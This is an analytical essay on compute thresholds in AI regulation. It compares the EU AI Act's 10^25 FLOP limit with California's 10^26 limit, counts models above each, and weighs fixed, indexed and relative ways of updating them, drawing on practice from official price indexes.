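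The difference can be large. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, and the developer keeps a tenth of them to train a 70-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on the kept tokens takes 4 × 10²² FLOP, about a twentieth as much. The Commission would count both if the data are private, while Erben and colleagues would count only the training.

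### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler's case for a compute threshold as a first filter rests mainly on measurability, advance knowledge and cost.

The EU's notification rule depends on developers knowing a model's training compute in advance. A developer can notify the Commission before training because it has already reserved the chips and planned the run, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators also ask for a second notification after training, when more is known about the risks.

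Most small developers can't afford a training run large enough to reach the higher limits. But a run of 10²³ FLOP, the EU's lowest limit, costs only about $190,000 at the October 2026 rental price. Many small companies could afford that, although the duties at that level are mostly about documentation.

Outsiders can check a reported total by comparing the two kinds of estimate, asking a cloud company how much hardware the developer rented, or seeing whether the model performs unusually well for its reported compute. None of these checks is conclusive. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission might need other governments' help to obtain cloud companies' records.

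The EU's limit works as a first filter, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that the limit misses. California's definition allows neither. This matters less for models above the limit, because the law mainly requires developers to examine their own models more closely and publish the results. But the law has no other way to cover models below the limit, which is a gap.

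### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a prominent 2024 criticism of compute thresholds that the relation between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, because small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues themselves report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%.

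Erben and colleagues reply that small models seem to lack larger models' flexible reasoning across subjects, and that the EU can designate a dangerous model regardless of its training compute. This is a good answer for specialised skills and for the EU, but not for California, whose legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed".

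California's limit may miss large general models too. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that GPT-5 took less. If these rough estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the limit when it was OpenAI's leading model.

Hooker also objected that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that lawmakers should explain their figures better. But a filter for the leading models only has to separate them from the rest, even if there is no natural boundary between safe and dangerous amounts of compute. The choice of figure therefore depends partly on how many models a regulator can examine, and the figure will need revision as training runs grow.

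Her complaint that the rules did not explain how to count unusual number formats and designs applies much less than it did in 2024, because the Commission now provides formulas, examples and a list of exclusions. Still, new training methods will keep creating cases that the list doesn't cover, and California's law has no comparable guidance.

The hardest objection to answer is that inference and distillation can raise a model's ability while adding little or nothing to the compute counted toward a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order attached any duty to inference. California's definition doesn't include inference after release either.

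Erben and colleagues reply that whoever runs a model decides how much inference compute to use, so it doesn't belong in a threshold for developers. They are right about who controls it, but leaving it out still makes the threshold a weaker guide to what a model can do. A better defence is that the threshold only has to select models for evaluation. Evaluators can then give each model plenty of compute per answer and measure the effect directly. That defence doesn't cover models below the threshold, which is why the EU's power to designate them is important.

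### How many models exceed the limits

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that may have. Its list runs only to about the middle of 2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. Two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶).

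Companies rarely publish enough information to determine a model's training compute precisely. Epoch AI labels 9 of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. For some models it inferred the compute from benchmark results, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Six of the 33 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so those models could be below the EU's threshold if the estimates are even modestly too high.

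The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI's range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ includes California's limit of 10²⁶. Grok-3 is much more clearly above the limit. Epoch AI considers the most confident estimates in its wider database accurate to within a factor of three, and an error that large would still leave Grok-3 above 10²⁶.

The list is not a count of models with legal duties in the EU, since it includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. It also lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both on an existing frontier model. If o1 and o3 share that model's pre-training run, the Commission would treat all three as one model.

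Forecasts also leave the current number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uncertain. In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected this number for three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

Published accounts also disagree about California's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that no current model meets the limit and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but Epoch AI's estimates contradict both claims. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the limit. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, which could be true only if those companies had at least begun to train models above the limit.

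## How to keep a threshold up to date

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP covers a different set of models every year because training runs grow, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Legislators who want to correct for this first have to decide what the limit should hold constant, because some choices would require raising it and others lowering it.

### Three ways to update 10²⁵ FLOP

EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so its limit is now three years old. The table shows what the limit would be today under three rules. The last column gives the cost of a training run at each new limit, assuming 40% utilisation and the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

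| What the rule holds constant | Change per year | Limit after three years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Divided by 3 (algorithmic progress) | 3.7 × 10²³ | $0.7 million |
| Cost of the hardware | Times 1.49 (price-performance) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $63 million |
| Distance from the largest training runs | Times 4 to 5 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | $1.2 to $2.4 billion |

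A threshold that held capability constant would cover any new model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Many small companies could afford to train such a model. The threshold would even cover one of the Commission's eight small reference models, which was trained with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

A threshold that held hardware cost constant would cover developers that can spend as much on a training run as 10²⁵ FLOP cost in 2023. It would no longer cover GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would still cover Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

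If the limit stayed a constant distance below the largest training runs, it would now be higher than the training compute of every model on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025. Only the few companies that have since trained a model above the limit would have duties. The same rule would have set the limit at about 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, and two models on the list exceeded that.

The capability rule depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the least certain rate. If that progress were 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, the limit would now be 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 32 hours. The cost rule depends on which price it uses. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a limit tied to one-year rental prices for an H100 would have fallen by 28%, while one tied to purchase prices would have risen.

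How a threshold should change depends on what the law does with models above it. Barnett considers a ban on training above a certain amount of compute because the resulting models could be catastrophically dangerous. That threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, or developers will be able to train dangerous models legally. If the law instead selects models for closer examination, the threshold can rise with the frontier, because regulators learn most from the newest models and have already examined the older ones. This works only if somebody acts on what the regulators learn, since the same dangerous abilities will later appear in models below the threshold.

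### The European debate

The AI Act gives the Commission mixed instructions for updating the limit. Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the limit when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, gives the same two examples. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit if it should correspond to a constant level of capability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if it should correspond to a constant cost.

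"State of the art" fits the third rule best. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission also says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one. It can do this through a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts itself under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls updating a statutory duty, but the duty applies only "when necessary", which leaves the Commission considerable room to wait.

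In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the duties began, the French government asked the Commission to update the limit and the other criteria by 2 August of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). France has a clear interest in a higher limit, because raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral AI that the legal publisher LexisNexis lists as above 10²⁵.

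Experts with no such interest, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also favoured a revision, combined with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

In February 2026 an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year leaked. According to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), they include a review of the compute threshold. Bertuzzi reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission put off work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Those criteria will become more urgent if the threshold rises, because the Commission will need its power of designation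 to cover capable models below it.

By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although analysts expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August with the threshold unchanged. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so Epoch AI's list alone would give each of them roughly one model to examine.

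The EU's threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2026. The national governments' AI Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare, including their use of compute, and a new threshold would be of little use without that ability.

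### The review procedure proposed for the EU

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower threshold also covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

A single correction to the threshold would soon be out of date. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, so neither threshold would have selected 10 to 20 models. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. If all developers kept to that pace, at least 33 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. The actual number may be lower, since newer models do not always take more compute to train.

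Erben and colleagues therefore propose that the authority enforcing the Act review the limit twice a year with technical experts. At each review, they would consider how many models the limit covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about algorithmic efficiency. Training runs roughly double in size every six months, so the authority would have to allow for that growth when setting each limit. It would also publish non-binding projections of later limits, so that developers can plan runs that take two to six months.

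Between reviews, a permanent expert body would follow developments and could call for an early change after a breakthrough. A minimum interval between changes would protect developers from constant revision. If evaluations repeatedly found little risk in the covered models, the authority would have reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models unless the law exempted those developed before a certain date. They would rely on designation for newer models that are dangerous despite using little compute.

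The procedure is sensible, but EU law may be too slow for it. After the Commission adopts a delegated act on the threshold, Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend this to six. A threshold set at one review might therefore take effect only when the next review begins. One remedy would be to review the threshold once a year and set it for the period after the objection deadline.

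The reviewers would also lack good evidence on algorithmic efficiency, because experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authority could pay for smaller, targeted experiments. They also warn that developers who know the review dates may time their projects and announcements to influence the result.

### Fixed, indexed and relative limits

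A fixed figure lets developers plan years ahead and gives lobbyists no regular occasion to ask for a change. California wrote its limit of 10²⁶ operations into a statute, SB 53, which also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether legislators should update the definition. The drawback is that a fixed figure falls further behind the largest training runs as they grow. If a limit starts at half the size of those runs and they grow 4.5-fold a year, it will be about half a per cent of their size after three years.

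Automatic indexation corrects the drift with a formula that legislators choose once, and anyone can calculate next year's limit from a published index. But the formula stays the same when conditions change. If every developer had followed OpenAI in training a better model with less compute, a limit that rose 4.5-fold a year would soon have covered nobody. An index of what is normal in the industry also doesn't measure what is dangerous. US auditors made a similar complaint about the old export limits on computers, which officials raised whenever faster machines became widely available.

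A relative limit follows the most advanced models, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This kind of limit is closest to the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, and it would stop rising if training runs stopped growing. But it makes one company's duties depend on another company's figures, which may be secret. A tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵) would be covered and Llama 3.1 405B would not. If the estimate for Grok-3 is wrong by a factor of three, the limit could be anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would cover both models, to 1.4 × 10²⁶, which would cover neither.

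Erben and colleagues warn that a leading developer could use this to move the limit by choosing what to disclose. They suggest following the growth trend of several developers instead. The authority could also set the limit at the size of, for example, the fifteenth-largest recent run, so that a single company exaggerating its compute could shift the limit by only one place in the ranking.

### Triggers that don't use compute

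Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to identify. They can identify a small model that is unusually capable, or one that improves greatly with more compute per answer. The Joint Research Centre has published a method for identifying high-impact capabilities, in the same collection as the compute study. However, developers can't test a model until they have trained it, so the duties would start later than they do now. Developers would also benefit from a low score, and could get one by giving the model poor instructions or too little time.

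The pass mark would need updating too. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, after which the test could hardly distinguish between leading models. A combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index stays useful for longer, but Epoch AI has already changed both its scale and its statistical model, so a law that set the limit at a score of 150 would have to name the version of the index.

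Company size is much easier to establish, because accountants already audit revenue and research spending. A trigger based on the company can cover everything it does, including models it uses only internally, and nobody has to decide which operations count as training. Research spending is the better of the two figures because it would include start-ups with large budgets but little revenue, which California exempts from its heavier duties.

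The weakness of a spending threshold is that it measures the company, while the risk comes from the model. A car maker with a large research budget may build nothing dangerous, while a small firm can fine-tune a powerful open model for very little money. California requires both a large training run and high revenue, which reduces the first problem but not the second. Thresholds set in money also go out of date, and adjusting them for ordinary inflation would hardly help because spending on AI has been growing many times faster than prices.

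The number of users matters for harms that grow with use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) gives the example of bias, which can become a systemic risk in a widely used model even if it is far from the frontier. The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and proposes that developers report reach once they pass certain thresholds. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

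A count of users is a poor guide to other dangers. It is zero before release, even though the developer may already be using the model to write code or do research. After release, a single user can be enough to carry out a cyberattack. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can count the people who run it on their own machines.

The EU's combination of a compute limit and a power to designate models covers more of these cases than any single trigger. The Commission can consider a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools when deciding whether to designate it, but this leaves developers with less certainty. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The objection applies mainly to designation, since a developer can at least calculate whether its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This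 is another reason to publish the criteria soon.

### What official price indexes teach

An indexed limit would need an official compute index, and no statistical office appears to publish one. These offices have long produced indexes used to set pensions, taxes and contract payments, and much of their practice would apply to a compute index.

The first rule for updating a threshold is to publish the method. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published the coefficients of its processor regression, so outsiders could see how much the result depended on counting cores. A compute index would need to publish similar detail about number formats, chip prices and the models it includes. Developers should be able to reproduce the limit that applies to them.

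Changes of method should be made on a fixed schedule. The official US price index for processors kept its matched-model method for years after Intel's pricing had made it unreliable. A review every few years might have caught the problem earlier. A fixed schedule also makes it harder to accuse officials of changing the formula to help or hurt a particular company.

The index must also be independent of the companies it affects, although much of the data has to come from them. In 2021, Amazon stopped publishing its performance rating for cloud machines, and AI developers can likewise stop announcing how much compute they use. Statistical offices deal with this by requiring companies to answer and keeping individual answers confidential. The EU could do something similar, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and provide the documentation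 on request. The Commission's AI Office can back such requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

The AI Office could collect these figures, but a separate body such as Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, should calculate the index. The AI Office has a small staff and has to examine every model above the limit, so it would have a reason to prefer a high limit.

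The hardest legal problems arise when statisticians discover that a published index was wrong. In 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it had understated the rise in consumer prices. Retired Americans had already received a pension increase of 2.4% based on the faulty figures, and Congress had to pass a law to compensate them for the missing 0.1 percentage points. Statisticians also consider the method behind Britain's Retail Prices Index flawed, but they will not correct it until 2030 because so many bonds and pensions depend on the index. Three large pension funds sued to stop that change and lost in 2022.

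US tax law handles revisions better. It adjusts tax brackets with a price index that the Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises for about a year. The statute therefore sets a date on which the published values become final for tax purposes, so later revisions don't change anyone's tax bill.

A compute limit would need such a rule even more, because its index would be far less precise. Suppose the office first reports that price-performance grew 49% a year and later corrects this to 40%, roughly the effect of rating one chip, the GB300, by its 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed. After three years, the correction would lower the limit at constant hardware cost from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been below the limit during training but above it after the correction. The law should therefore fix each limit before the start of the training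 runs it covers, and let corrections change only later limits.
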